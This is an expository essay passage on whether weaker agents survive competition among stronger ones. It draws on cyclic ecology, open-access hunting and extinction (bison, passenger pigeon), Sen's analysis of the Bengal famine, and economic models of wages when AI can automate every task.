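In the three-person duel, A is better than B and B is better than C. Some species have no such order and compete in a loop, just as rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, found that the least competitive of three such species should have the largest population. When population sizes fluctuate, it is also the least likely to die out.

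*Zero-One Survival Behavior of Cyclically Competing Species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple version. When a member of species A meets a member of B, the A may replace the B with another A. B replaces C and C replaces A in the same way. Suppose A replaces B at a rate of 0.2, while B replaces C and C replaces A at 0.4. The populations balance when A and B each make up 40% of the total and C makes up 20%. A is the slowest to replace its victims, but this leaves many Bs alive to keep down C, A's only enemy.

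The balance does not last, because random fluctuations eventually eliminate two of the species. In simulations, Berr and colleagues found that the species with the slowest rate was the most likely to survive in populations above about 100. As population size increases without limit, that species' chance of surviving approaches certainty.

Experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli* are consistent with much of this. Kerr and colleagues (2002) used one strain that made a toxin, one that resisted it and one that was sensitive to it. The toxin killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker. All three survived the seven-day experiment when the bacteria interacted only with their neighbours, but only the resistant strain survived when they mixed freely. Berr and colleagues calculated from the measured growth rates that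 the resistant strain was the weakest of the three by their definition.

In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) built a loop of three strains, each carrying a toxin. In separate pairings, Red eliminated Green before the fifth day, Green eliminated Blue by the sixth, and Blue took seven days to eliminate Red. When all three shared a plate, Blue, which had the weakest toxin, won at four of five starting densities. At the other, all three survived for the full 30 days.

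Liao and colleagues tested whether Blue had won because it attacked Red, the strongest strain, rather than because its own toxin was weak. They changed the strains' immunities so that each one attacked the strain that had previously attacked it. Green now attacked Red, but Blue won again. In their computer model, the weakest strain did not always win. The middle strain usually won if its toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest strain's, and the strongest could win if it started in the centre of a set of rings, where the middle strain shielded it from the strain that attacked it.

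The "weakest" species in these loops can still kill one of its rivals, and it eventually wins by doing so. Setting A's rate to zero in the equations of Berr and colleagues, while keeping the other two rates equal, shows what happens to a species that can't replace any other. If each species starts with a third of the total, C replaces A while B replaces C. C disappears when A still makes up about 13% of the total, so roughly four in ten of the As survive.

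The A agents survive because B attacks their enemy and leaves them alone. If B could also replace A, even slowly, B would eventually take everything. Fighting among the strong therefore protects the weak only when the agent attacking their enemy does not want the same things from them.

### Harm to bystanders

Toxins can also kill strains that pose no threat to others. *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* describes experiments in which a droplet holding equal numbers of toxin-making, resistant and sensitive bacteria spread outwards across an empty surface. The toxin acted at long range, and the sensitive strain died out while the other two took over the advancing edge. This happened even though the sensitive strain grew fastest and the three strains competed in a loop, which might have been expected to keep them all alive.

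Human wars harm people far from the fighting too. FSIN, a network that monitors food crises, reported that the war in Ukraine disrupted farming and trade around the Black Sea and contributed to high world food prices in the first half of 2022. It hurt poor countries that import much of their food and were already struggling after the pandemic. Somalia, for example, had bought almost all its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine in 2021. FSIN said the war's precise effect on hunger is hard to measure.

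A nuclear war could do far more harm of this kind. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Researchers have used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have left. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stocks in the first year and give people half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country would share its food to keep as many people alive as possible. The estimates use 2010 populations, which totalled 6.7 billion people across the countries in the model.

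| War | Nuclear weapons | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
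| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The wars with the same number of weapons differ in the size of the bombs. India and Pakistan together had about 1.4 billion people in 2010. So even if everyone there starved after the largest of their wars, more than a billion people in other countries would also have no food.

The true share of deaths elsewhere would probably be higher, because the cooling is worst far to the north. After the largest war between India and Pakistan, available food falls by about 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan. It falls by 79% in the United States, 82% in China and 89% in Russia, none of which fought. These figures leave out local bomb damage, which would make things much worse in India and Pakistan, but they show that bystanders can lose more food to a war's side effects than the countries that fight it.

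None of these outcomes is extinction. Even the largest war would leave enough food for about 1.4 billion people. Australia would keep much of its wheat harvest, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. The cooling would ease after about a decade, and the survivors would need less food in total than the prewar population did.

The estimates omit some things that would kill more people, such as radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. They also omit foods that could keep more people alive, such as mushrooms, which need little or no sunlight, and crops that tolerate cold better. The number of survivors could therefore be much lower or much higher than estimated.

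### When rivalry protects, does nothing or kills

Three effects of fighting matter in the Lotka–Volterra example. Fighting multiplies the number of strong agents by some factor *f*, the amount each one takes by *h*, and the number of places for the weak by *g*. The weak survive if

*gK₂* > *fhαK₁*.

Fighting therefore helps the weak when *fh* is less than *g*, that is, when it cuts the strong's total take by a larger proportion than it cuts what the land can provide for the weak. The third premise fails if the difference between these cuts is large enough to reverse the inequality and the fighting lasts.

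A smaller gap only delays extinction. If fighting reduces the strong from 1,000 to 700 and changes nothing else, they still take 420 places from the weak, who have only 400. Even after the war that halved the strong and ruined land, a small remnant of the weak would shrink by 2% a year, which is slower than the 5% in peace but would still end in extinction. Threats that never lead to violence help the weak only if they make the strong hold back, as Wenger expects them to.

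Fighting can also kill weak agents that would have survived in peacetime. Suppose each strong agent takes 0.3 places from the weak instead of 0.6. In peacetime, the strong take 300 of the 400 places, and 100 of the weak survive. A war then halves the number of strong agents, so they would take only 150 places, but it also cuts the total to 140, and the weak die out. This can happen only if the war reduces the weak's means of life by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of strong agents, as it might if the strong had stores or shelters and the weak had none.

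The outcome also depends on how the war ends. If the families fight to a stalemate that keeps their herds small for generations, the foragers may live on the empty land between the camps. If one family wins and its cattle multiply until they fill the plain, the foragers will starve, as they would have without the war.

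## Hunting and harvesting to extinction under open access

Powerful agents may want to hunt or harvest weaker agents, not just take the resources they live on. Suppose the herding families also hunt the antelope on the plain and sell the meat. The antelope are now the weaker agents. Anyone with a horse and a rifle may shoot as many as he likes, and nobody can keep anyone else out. No hunter wants the antelope to die out, but whether they do depends largely on how many are left when hunting stops being worth the effort.

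### When hunting stops paying

The economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer developed the standard model of open-access harvesting in the 1950s. They had fish in mind, but the model works for antelope too. Let *N* be the number of antelope, *K* the number the plain would hold without hunting, and *r* the yearly growth rate of a small herd. If each day of hunting kills a fraction *q* of the herd, and the hunters put in *E* days a year between them, the herd changes each year by

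*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *qEN*.

An antelope sells for *p*, and a day's hunting costs *c*, including what the hunter could have earned elsewhere. A day brings in *pqN*. While that is more than *c*, newcomers join the hunt. Once it is less, some hunters give up. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, express this by letting the amount of hunting grow or shrink in proportion to profit. It settles only when revenue equals cost, so that *pqN* = *c*. This leaves a herd of

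*N* = *c*/(*pq*).

For example, let *K* be 1,000, *p* be 10 and *q* be 0.001. If a day's hunting costs 2, the hunters leave 200 antelope. If better rifles cut the cost to 0.2, they leave 20. In both cases the hunters make no profit, and they would all earn more if they all hunted less. But a hunter who spares an antelope leaves it for someone else to shoot, as in the tragedy of the commons.

The break-even herd is the smallest herd that can sustain hunters, just as R* is the lowest resource level that can sustain algae. Hunters who can make a living from a smaller herd will keep hunting after the others have quit.

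A family that owned all the antelope would hunt less. To keep the herd steady, it would kill exactly as many animals each year as the herd added. Killing one costs *c*/(*qN*), so the yearly profit would be

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)(*p* − *c*/(*qN*)) = *rp*(1 − *N*/*K*)(*N* − *c*/(*pq*)).

This is zero when the herd is at *K* or *c*/(*pq*), and highest halfway between them. An owner who values future profits as much as present ones would therefore keep 600 antelope when a day costs 2, and 510 when it costs 0.2.

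If *r* is 0.2, the owner with 600 antelope kills 48 a year in 80 days of hunting and makes a profit of 320. The open-access hunters, with 200 antelope, kill 32 a year in 160 days and make no profit.

Suppose that *n* families can keep newcomers out but make no agreement with one another. If each chooses the steady amount of hunting that earns it the most, given what the others do, the herd's size settles at (*K* + *nc*/(*pq*))/(*n* + 1).

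| Who hunts | Antelope left if a day costs 2 | Antelope left if a day costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 600 | 510 |
| Two rivals | 467 | 347 |
| Ten rivals | 273 | 109 |
| Anyone who likes | 200 | 20 |

Fewer antelope remain as more hunters compete, but some survive even when entry is unlimited. This is a problem for the second premise, that each strong agent gains by taking more whatever the others do. A hunter gains by shooting another antelope only while the herd is above the break-even level, and the other hunters reduce it to that level.

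### Why the model never reaches zero

When a day of hunting costs 2, killing an antelope costs 10 if 200 remain, 100 if 20 remain and 2,000 if only one remains. Nobody will spend 2,000 to earn 10. As Courchamp and colleagues point out, the cost of a kill rises without limit as the herd approaches zero, so the hunters always stop before the herd is extinct.

Fraser, Roberts and Brock write in *The economics of species extinction* that many researchers therefore doubt that hunting alone often exterminates a species. They cite a study of the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, which found that the Tasmanian government's bounty was unlikely to have caused its extinction.

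But the model allows fractions of an animal. If a day's hunting cost 0.002, hunters would break even with a fifth of an antelope left on the plain, which in practice means none. A large enough fall in costs can therefore drive a population to extinction on its own.

Most known ways for hunting to cause extinction require a smaller fall in costs, or none. Below some minimum viable population, animals may fail to replace themselves, perhaps because they cannot find mates. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concluded that extinction depends only on whether the smallest population worth hunting is below this minimum. If antelope die out whenever fewer than 50 remain, they survive at a hunting cost of 2, because hunting stops at 200 animals, but not at a cost of 0.2, because hunting would stop only at 20. Berck added that a temporary halt in hunting may save a population if enough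 animals remain when it begins.

The price may also rise as the animals become rarer. Suppose collectors pay 10 for an antelope plus a premium of 64,000/*N*², and a day's hunting costs 2.

| Antelope left | Price of one | Cost of killing one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| 160 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 25 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 170 | 100 |

The herd settles at 160. If a hard winter cuts it to 80, hunting loses money and the herd recovers. But if the winter cuts it below 40, hunting becomes profitable again and stays profitable until the last antelope is dead. Courchamp and colleagues call this the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the ecologists' term for cases in which small populations grow more slowly or shrink.

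Researchers found that rarer butterflies fetched higher prices in Papua New Guinea, after allowing for size, and that rarer wild goats and sheep cost more to shoot as trophies. They also looked at 89 species that had been smuggled at some time and had moved to the strictest category of international trade protection. For 23 of these, illegal trade peaked within about a year of the change. The change may have drawn attention to the species' rarity, as the researchers suggest, but smugglers may also have been stocking up before controls tightened.

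A price that rises as a species becomes rarer can drive it to extinction only if the price rises faster than the cost of finding the animals, which is harder to show. The great auk may be an example. Hunters made this seabird rare by killing it for food and feathers, and museums and collectors then competed for the remaining skins and eggs. *Fatal attraction* (Angulo, Deves and colleagues, 2009), a survey of visitors to a zoo, noted that researchers had not yet established whether the general public values rarity or only a minority of hobbyists does.

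The Gordon–Schaefer model also assumes that a day's hunting kills fewer animals as the herd shrinks. This may be wrong for animals that crowd together, since a hunter who finds a group can kill as many as before. With *r* at 0.2, a herd of 500 antelope adds 50 a year, the most a herd of any size can add on this plain. If the hunters killed 60 a year however few remained, a herd of 1,000 would last about 51 years, and the last 100 animals would disappear in the final two years.

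Hunters can also exterminate one species while living on another. Suppose deer share the plain with the antelope, and a small herd of deer grows by 10% a year. Deer are worth so little that they do not affect how much anyone hunts, but hunters shoot any they meet. The antelope support 160 days of hunting a year, which kill 16% of the deer. A herd of 1,000 deer would fall to one in about 99 years, however hard the last few were to find. In general, a species dies out if *qE* is greater than its own *r*, so slow breeders die out first. Introduced cats and rats can exterminate island birds in the same way.

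Destroying habitat can wipe out animals that nobody hunts, and it also makes hunting more deadly. *Primates in peril*, which covers Brazil, Madagascar, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cites evidence that primates' local density may stay about the same as their range shrinks. If farms take nine-tenths of the plain and the antelope crowd into the rest, a hunter who covers the same ground each day kills ten times as large a share of them. The break-even herd then falls from 200 to 20. Fraser and colleagues think most extinctions involving heavy harvesting result from such combinations.

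### When a single owner would kill them all

A single owner may also choose extinction, as Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. An owner who leaves an antelope alive has in effect invested its price in the growth of the herd. If the money would grow faster elsewhere, he would do better to kill the antelope and sell it.

Let *d* be the owner's discount rate, the yearly return he could earn on other investments. If hunting costs nothing, he keeps the herd at the size where one more antelope would add exactly *d* to its yearly growth:

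*r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*) = *d*, which gives *N* = (*K*/2)(1 − *d*/*r*).

The herd he chooses shrinks as *d* rises and reaches zero when *d* equals *r*. The discount rate must therefore be at least as high as the fastest rate at which the animals can multiply. Sinn (1982) points out that Clark also requires the price to stay above the cost of a kill even as the population approaches zero. The importance of this condition is clear from the herds an owner would keep with *r* at 0.2:

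| Discount rate | Hunting costs nothing | A day costs 0.2 | A day costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 510 | 600 |
| 5% | 375 | 391 | 523 |
| 10% | 250 | 278 | 459 |
| 20% | 0 | 105 | 370 |
| 40% | 0 | 38 | 290 |

As the discount rate rises without limit, the owner's herd shrinks toward the open-access level. An owner in this model therefore never leaves fewer antelope than a crowd of rivals would. But if hunting costs nothing, the rivals kill every antelope, and so does an owner who is impatient enough. For a species that grows by 2% a year, an owner who can earn an ordinary 5% return on other investments is impatient enough. Clark applied this reasoning to blue whales, which breed slowly.

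Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, changed the model so that each extra animal killed in a year is worth less to the owner than the one before. A high discount rate then no longer guarantees extinction, because an owner who starts with a large population may do best to keep it. Extinction also becomes possible at a low discount rate if the population is barely above the minimum viable level. Rebuilding it would take so long that the owner may earn more by killing the rest, provided that some hunting is still profitable below that level. Cropper noted that open-access harvesting could have reduced the population to that point. Hunters who reach an agreement only then may therefore decide to kill the remaining animals.

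So a joint decision by the strong is not in itself a protection for the weak.

### The North American bison

About 25 to 30 million bison lived in North America in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to eliminate those east of the Mississippi, by farming their land and hunting them for food. The 10 to 15 million that still lived on the Great Plains around 1865 then disappeared in little more than a decade. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states.

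*Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011) traces this slaughter to tanners in England and Germany, who found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather in about 1870. Anyone could hunt bison, and thousands may have joined in. Bison hides made up only 3 to 4% of world hide exports even in the peak year, so their price did not fall much as hides flooded the market or rise much as bison became scarce. Hunters therefore got no warning from the price that bison were running out. Taylor calculates that the plains could have sustained a kill of at most about 750,000 bison a year. In 1875 the United States exported over a million bison hides, and many other bison were killed whose hides never reached a port.

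By Taylor's figures, a crew of four with a good hunter could take in about $4,500 a month, while the men could have earned about $200 in other jobs. If the crew's kills had fallen in proportion to the number of bison, it could have covered those wages until about 4% of the original number remained, or roughly half a million animals. Including the cost of ammunition and wagons would raise that threshold. The Gordon–Schaefer model therefore explains why hunting boomed, but not why so few bison survived.

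Because bison gathered in herds, hunters may have been able to keep killing them in large numbers until the end. Some buyers valued rarity, and the prices of robes and trophies rose during the last years of the slaughter. In 1886, William Hornaday of the Smithsonian Institution estimated that fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states. He was organising expeditions at the time to shoot some for a museum display.

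Fighting among powerful agents sometimes protects weaker ones for a while, as it did the northern bison herd. Hide hunters on the northern plains risked attack by the Sioux, and the herd lasted until the US Army had defeated the Sioux. The hunt then peaked in 1881 or 1882, and traders shipped the last hides in 1884.

Nobody recorded how many bison died. Taylor estimates that the United States exported about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, which implies nearly nine million dead animals. These estimates come from trade statistics that lump cattle and bison hides together, but they are consistent with import data from Britain and France, where tanners could use bison hides. During the southern slaughter, the American share of those countries' raw hide imports rose by almost five percentage points from close to zero. Taylor calls the case "largely circumstantial".

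Other explanations fit less well. The Union Pacific Railroad had crossed bison country by 1867, four or five years before the boom. Taylor found accounts of soldiers killing tens or hundreds of bison, but not millions. But hunting for purposes other than European leather could also destroy a herd. In Canada, Native and Métis hunters (people of mixed European and Native descent) had eliminated a smaller herd by 1879, before the American hide hunters came north. They hunted for food, for the robe trade and to supply the Hudson's Bay Company with dried meat.

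The hide hunters had no common plan, but the lack of legal protection for bison was partly a political choice. Congress passed a bill in 1874 to restrict the killing of female bison, and President Grant let it lapse by not signing it. His Secretary of the Interior had written in 1873 that he would not much regret the loss of the bison, because of how it would affect Native peoples.

Open access nearly destroyed the bison, but the species survived because a few ranchers caught live animals and bred them as private property. The ranchers needed only a few dozen animals to start with, and almost all bison today descend from five of these herds.

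### The passenger pigeon

The naturalist A. W. Schorger estimated that three to five billion passenger pigeons lived in North America when Europeans arrived. The species became extinct in 1914, when the last bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo.

Passenger pigeons nested in enormous colonies, where hunters could net or shoot them by the thousand. In the nineteenth century, the telegraph told professional hunters where the birds were nesting, and railways carried the hunters in and the meat out. Colonies may have become harder to find as they became fewer, but a hunter who reached one could still fill his nets. Each pair usually raised one chick a year, so a raid on a colony could destroy most of that year's young.

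By the 1890s too few pigeons remained to support professional hunters, but the decline continued. The biologist Tim Halliday argued in 1980 that the pigeons needed large colonies to breed successfully, perhaps because predators could eat only a small share of the eggs and chicks in a large colony. If so, the minimum viable population was far above the smallest population worth hunting, as Berck's condition requires.

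Settlers were also clearing the forests whose nuts the pigeons ate. Hung and colleagues (2014) concluded from DNA that pigeon numbers had always risen and fallen sharply, so hunting may have coincided with a natural low. Murray and colleagues (2017) used more DNA and found that the population had been large and stable for about 20,000 years. If the second study is right, there was no natural low, but neither study separates the effects of hunting from those of clearing the forests.

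### Large mammals after people arrived

North America lost most of its largest mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, near the end of the last ice age. The palaeontologist John Alroy (2001) simulated how human hunters might have affected 41 species of large plant-eaters. He assumed that the human population grew slowly and people killed whatever they came across instead of seeking out the biggest animals. The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species died out or survived.

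Nobody in the simulation tries to exterminate a species. Large animals breed slowly, so even modest hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce. People who could also eat other game and plants did not starve when a species became scarce. The decline took many centuries, so hunters in any one generation may not have noticed it.

The score of 32 out of 41 is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing that every species would die out would also have been right for most of them. A simulation also shows only that hunting could have caused the extinctions. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer found strong evidence that early Americans hunted mammoths and mastodons, but not that they hunted the other extinct species. The climate was changing at the same time, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) found that large-mammal numbers in North America followed changes in temperature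 more closely than changes in the human population.

Supporters of the hunting explanation reply that the same kinds of animals had survived earlier swings between cold and warm climates. Sandom and colleagues (2014) compared losses around the world and found that they matched the history of human arrival better than climate change did. Islands offer a clearer test because people reached many of them much later. New Zealand's moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of human settlement, with no climate change comparable to the end of an ice age. People hunted moa and also burned forests, and they almost certainly caused the extinction. The evidence for North America is less clear, and a warming climate may have made its animals easier to wipe out.

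### Rules that users make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), that people who share a resource often make rules for using it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated so that each had a turn at the best ones. Ostrom found that such arrangements tended to last where people knew who had a right to the resource, watched one another and punished offenders, gently at first. She also described groups that failed to agree on any rules.

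Ostrom's villagers were cooperating in two of the four senses used here. They practised agreed restraint by capping the number of cows, and they enforced common law by fining offenders. Her cases are good evidence that open access is less common than Hardin's essay suggests, but not that a resource would survive if its users had no rules.

Rules can also disappear. Taylor reports the economist Dean Lueck's suggestion that Native peoples had managed the bison as common property until pressure from the army and settlers broke down their rules. Hunters in the Andes had almost exterminated the vicuña, a relative of the llama, before governments introduced new rules that gave local communities the right to shear the animals and sell the wool. Fraser and colleagues credit this change with the vicuña's recovery.

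Such rules help the weak most when the strong want to keep them alive. If the families on the plain agreed to hunt as a single owner would, they would cut their hunting from 160 days a year to 80. The antelope would recover to 600 and the deer would settle at 200. But any species whose numbers could grow by only 5% a year would still die out if the hunters shot 8% of it each year, because an agreement about antelope gives them no reason to spare other species.

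## Losing the means of life through market prices

The herding families could starve the foragers without theft, violence or trespass. Suppose the foragers have given up gathering and now live by weaving baskets, which they sell to buy grain. The families start fattening cattle on the same grain and bid against one another for it. The price climbs until a day's weaving no longer buys a day's food. A family that bought less grain would only leave more for the other families' cattle.

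Trade like this needs peace and enough law to stop buyers from seizing the grain, so the families are cooperating in two of the four senses. But they have no plan against the foragers and no agreement to buy less.

### How people starve when food exists

The best-known account of such deaths is *Poverty and Famines* (1981) by the economist Amartya Sen, which argues that people can starve even where there is plenty of food. Everyone owns something, even if it is only the ability to work, and can use it to get goods by farming, making things, selling them or claiming benefits. Sen called all the combinations of goods a person could get in these ways her exchange entitlement. If none of them includes enough food, she will starve unless someone gives her charity.

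*The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) gives the example of a fisherman who lives on rice. He may go hungry because he loses his boat or catches too little. He may also go hungry with his usual catch, if fish no longer sells for enough to buy the rice he needs. In that case prices alone cause his hunger, and his neighbours may still be eating normally.

Let *w* be a person's daily wage, *v* her income from property, *b* any benefits she can claim and *F* the cost of a day's food. She can eat enough only while

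*w* + *v* + *b* ≥ *F*.

The total supply of food does not appear in this inequality. A bad harvest matters because it raises *F*, but *F* also rises when other people grow richer and buy more.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main case was the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. Osmani puts the deaths at two to three million, while the official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million. Many victims died of cholera, malaria or smallpox after the worst of the hunger had passed.

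In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice rose from about 14 rupees per maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Sen also found wage records for unskilled farm workers in one rural district, where shops sold rice by the seer (about 0.93 kilograms).

| | December 1941 | November 1942 | May 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a seer of rice, in rupees | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
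| A man's daily wage, in rupees | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Rice that the wage would buy, in kilograms | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The wage rose by about a third over the whole period, but by May 1943 it bought a quarter as much rice. That would feed one man and leave almost nothing for his family. Barbers did even worse, since a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in 1941.

Sen calculated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above the 1941 supply, when there was no famine. After allowing for wheat, late imports and population growth, he still found about 7% more food per person in 1943 than in 1941.

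He blamed the price rise largely on war spending. The government paid for military construction partly by printing money, and many people in the war economy had more to spend. Employers and public bodies in Calcutta, with government support, guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. In March 1943 the authorities resumed buying rice in the countryside at market prices, and prices there jumped. Farm wages, which had adapted to decades of stable prices, lagged far behind.

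The pattern of destitution fits this account. A survey of 386 villages found that 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of families who farmed as peasants or sharecroppers. Sharecroppers often owned no more land than labourers did, but they received their income in rice.

Critics think Sen underestimated the shortage. A cyclone and floods had damaged the winter crop, and Japan had occupied Burma, which used to send rice to Bengal. The official inquiry concluded that a serious shortage was the main cause of the famine. Sen relied on crop estimates that statisticians had long criticised, and nobody had recorded how much rice remained from earlier harvests. The historian Mark Tauger later used yields from two research stations to argue that plant disease had destroyed much more of the 1942 crop than the official figures suggest.

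Peter Bowbrick, an agricultural economist, accuses Sen of misreporting his sources in more than 30 places. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, he asks why wartime inflation should have struck only Bengal and why it should have stopped after a harvest. He also thinks officials made Sen's mistake at the time. In *The Bengal Famine*, he writes that the provincial government blamed speculators and sold grain in Calcutta to frighten them into releasing their stocks, while it struggled to find rice to buy in the countryside. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda also finds that there was a real shortage, but mainly blames the British authorities for putting the war ahead of relief.

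Scholars still dispute how much of the price rise came from scarcity. But whatever happened to the harvest, purchasing power determined who went hungry. Labourers were ruined more than three times as often as peasants and sharecroppers, which a shortage shared equally would not have caused.

The Bengal famine is still an imperfect example of peaceful trade causing deaths. The government had removed boats from much of the river delta, and rice from parts of the coast, so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. This deprived fishermen of their living and made rice harder to transport. The famine also did not come close to causing extinction, since at least nineteen in twenty people in Bengal survived it.

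### What trade guarantees

People often doubt that trade could starve the weak because both sides gain from it, even if one side is better at everything. This follows from comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other things to do it than someone else would.

For example, suppose that in a day a herder can produce 12 meals or 6 baskets, while a forager can produce 2 meals or 2 baskets. The herder gives up 2 meals to make a basket and the forager only 1, so the forager has a comparative advantage in baskets. If they trade at 1.5 meals per basket, the forager weaves 2 baskets and gets 3 meals instead of 2. The herder gives 3 meals for the baskets instead of giving up 4 to make them himself, so each is one meal better off.

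But suppose the forager's household needs 5 meals a day. It gathered 6 before the herders bought the best land. It now gets 3, which is more than the 2 it would get without trade but too few to live on. Rivalry between herders might raise the price of a basket, but never above 2 meals, because at that price the herders would do just as well making their own. Even at that price, the household would get only 4 meals and starve.

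Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do better by trading than by refusing to trade, given what they have now. They may still end up worse off than before, or without enough to survive.

### When the land earns more than the worker

Suppose a worker earns 10 a day, and the plot of land that feeds one person rents for 3. If rent is his only cost, he has 7 left after feeding himself. Several firms then discover a use for the land that is worth 15 a day per plot. They compete for plots until the rent reaches 15. The worker still earns 10, which now rents only two-thirds of the land he needs, so he starves.

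A worker who owns his plot is safe while his title holds. He can keep growing food, or he can let the plot for 15, spend that on food and keep his wage of 10. A worker who owns a fraction *s* of a plot can survive if 10 + 15*s* is at least 15, so he needs a third of a plot. In general, if the rent is *ρ* and the wage is *w*, he needs

*s* ≥ 1 − *w*/*ρ*.

At a rent of 30, he needs to own two-thirds of a plot to survive, and at 100 he needs nine-tenths. As rents rise, survival depends less on wages and more on ownership.

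If the firms formed a cartel, they would offer only slightly more than 10, enough to outbid the workers. The landless would starve either way, but the owners would collect less rent. Rivalry among the strong therefore helps only those weak agents who own something the strong want.

Better farming could also save the landless. If a plot fed five people instead of one, each person's food would cost 3 a day even at a rent of 15. People starve only if rents grow faster than wages and harvests per plot combined.

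### The fate of working horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance, just as horses did when farmers bought tractors. The United States had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 26 million in the late 1910s. By 1960 about 3 million remained.

A horse could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1900, and it surely had a comparative advantage in something. Feed had become cheaper, but Noah Smith (2024) explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses also took up stable space in cities and people's time, which had become more valuable in other uses. In the inequality, *w* had fallen below the full cost of keeping a horse.

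The comparison with people fails in some important ways. Horses owned nothing, so *v* was zero. They could not vote for pensions, so *b* was also zero, apart from what their owners gave them out of kindness. Their owners also decided whether the horses bred. People may keep an income without working, and they may have a government that answers to them.

Horses did not die out, either. Several million live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

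### Wages when machines can do every job

Several economists have modelled what would happen to wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. Automation takes tasks away from workers, while investment adds machines that make workers more valuable in the tasks only they can do.

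For example, suppose that a unit of output requires ten different tasks, and that each worker or machine can do one task a day. Workers can do any of the tasks, but machines can do only those that engineers have automated. With 100 workers, competition would produce these results:

| Tasks automated | Machines | Daily output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 600 | 50 | 0.5 |
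| 9 | 600 | 70 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 0.1 |

When machines can do eight of the ten tasks, output depends on how many workers are available for the other two, and wages are high. Automating a ninth task raises output but leaves some workers with only work that a machine can also do, so every worker's wage falls to what a machine adds to output. If the firms then build 400 more machines, workers become scarce again and the wage rises to 1. Once machines can do all ten tasks, the wage falls to 0.1 and stays there, however rich the economy becomes.

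Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but that wages collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result. He argues that under AGI, a worker is worth the computing power needed to replace her, which has value because it has other uses. Total wages never fall below what they were in an economy without AGI or computing power. If they did, a group of workers could separate from the rest of the economy, produce as people did before, and earn the old wages.

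The wage is at this floor, 0.1, in the first and last rows of the table. The floor is low, though, and a worker who earned 1 before the last task was automated would lose nine-tenths of her wage in falling to it. Restrepo also finds that total wages can drop suddenly as automation proceeds, and that labour's share of income shrinks toward zero.

His proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the walled-off group has to bid for it against the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that the total of wages and rents would rise even if that supply did not. On the plot above, the total rose from 13 to 25 because the rent went from 3 to 15 while the wage stayed at 10, but the worker without land starved.

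Scarce land is central to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay from a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It uses a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ,

where *L* is labour (including AIs), *K* is now capital such as factories and machines, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is *aY*/*L*.

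Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, and that AGI multiplies both labour and capital by 100 while land stays fixed. Output then grows about 40-fold. With 100 times as many workers, the wage falls by 60%, while the rent on land rises 40-fold. Technology would have to become two and a half times as productive to keep wages level.

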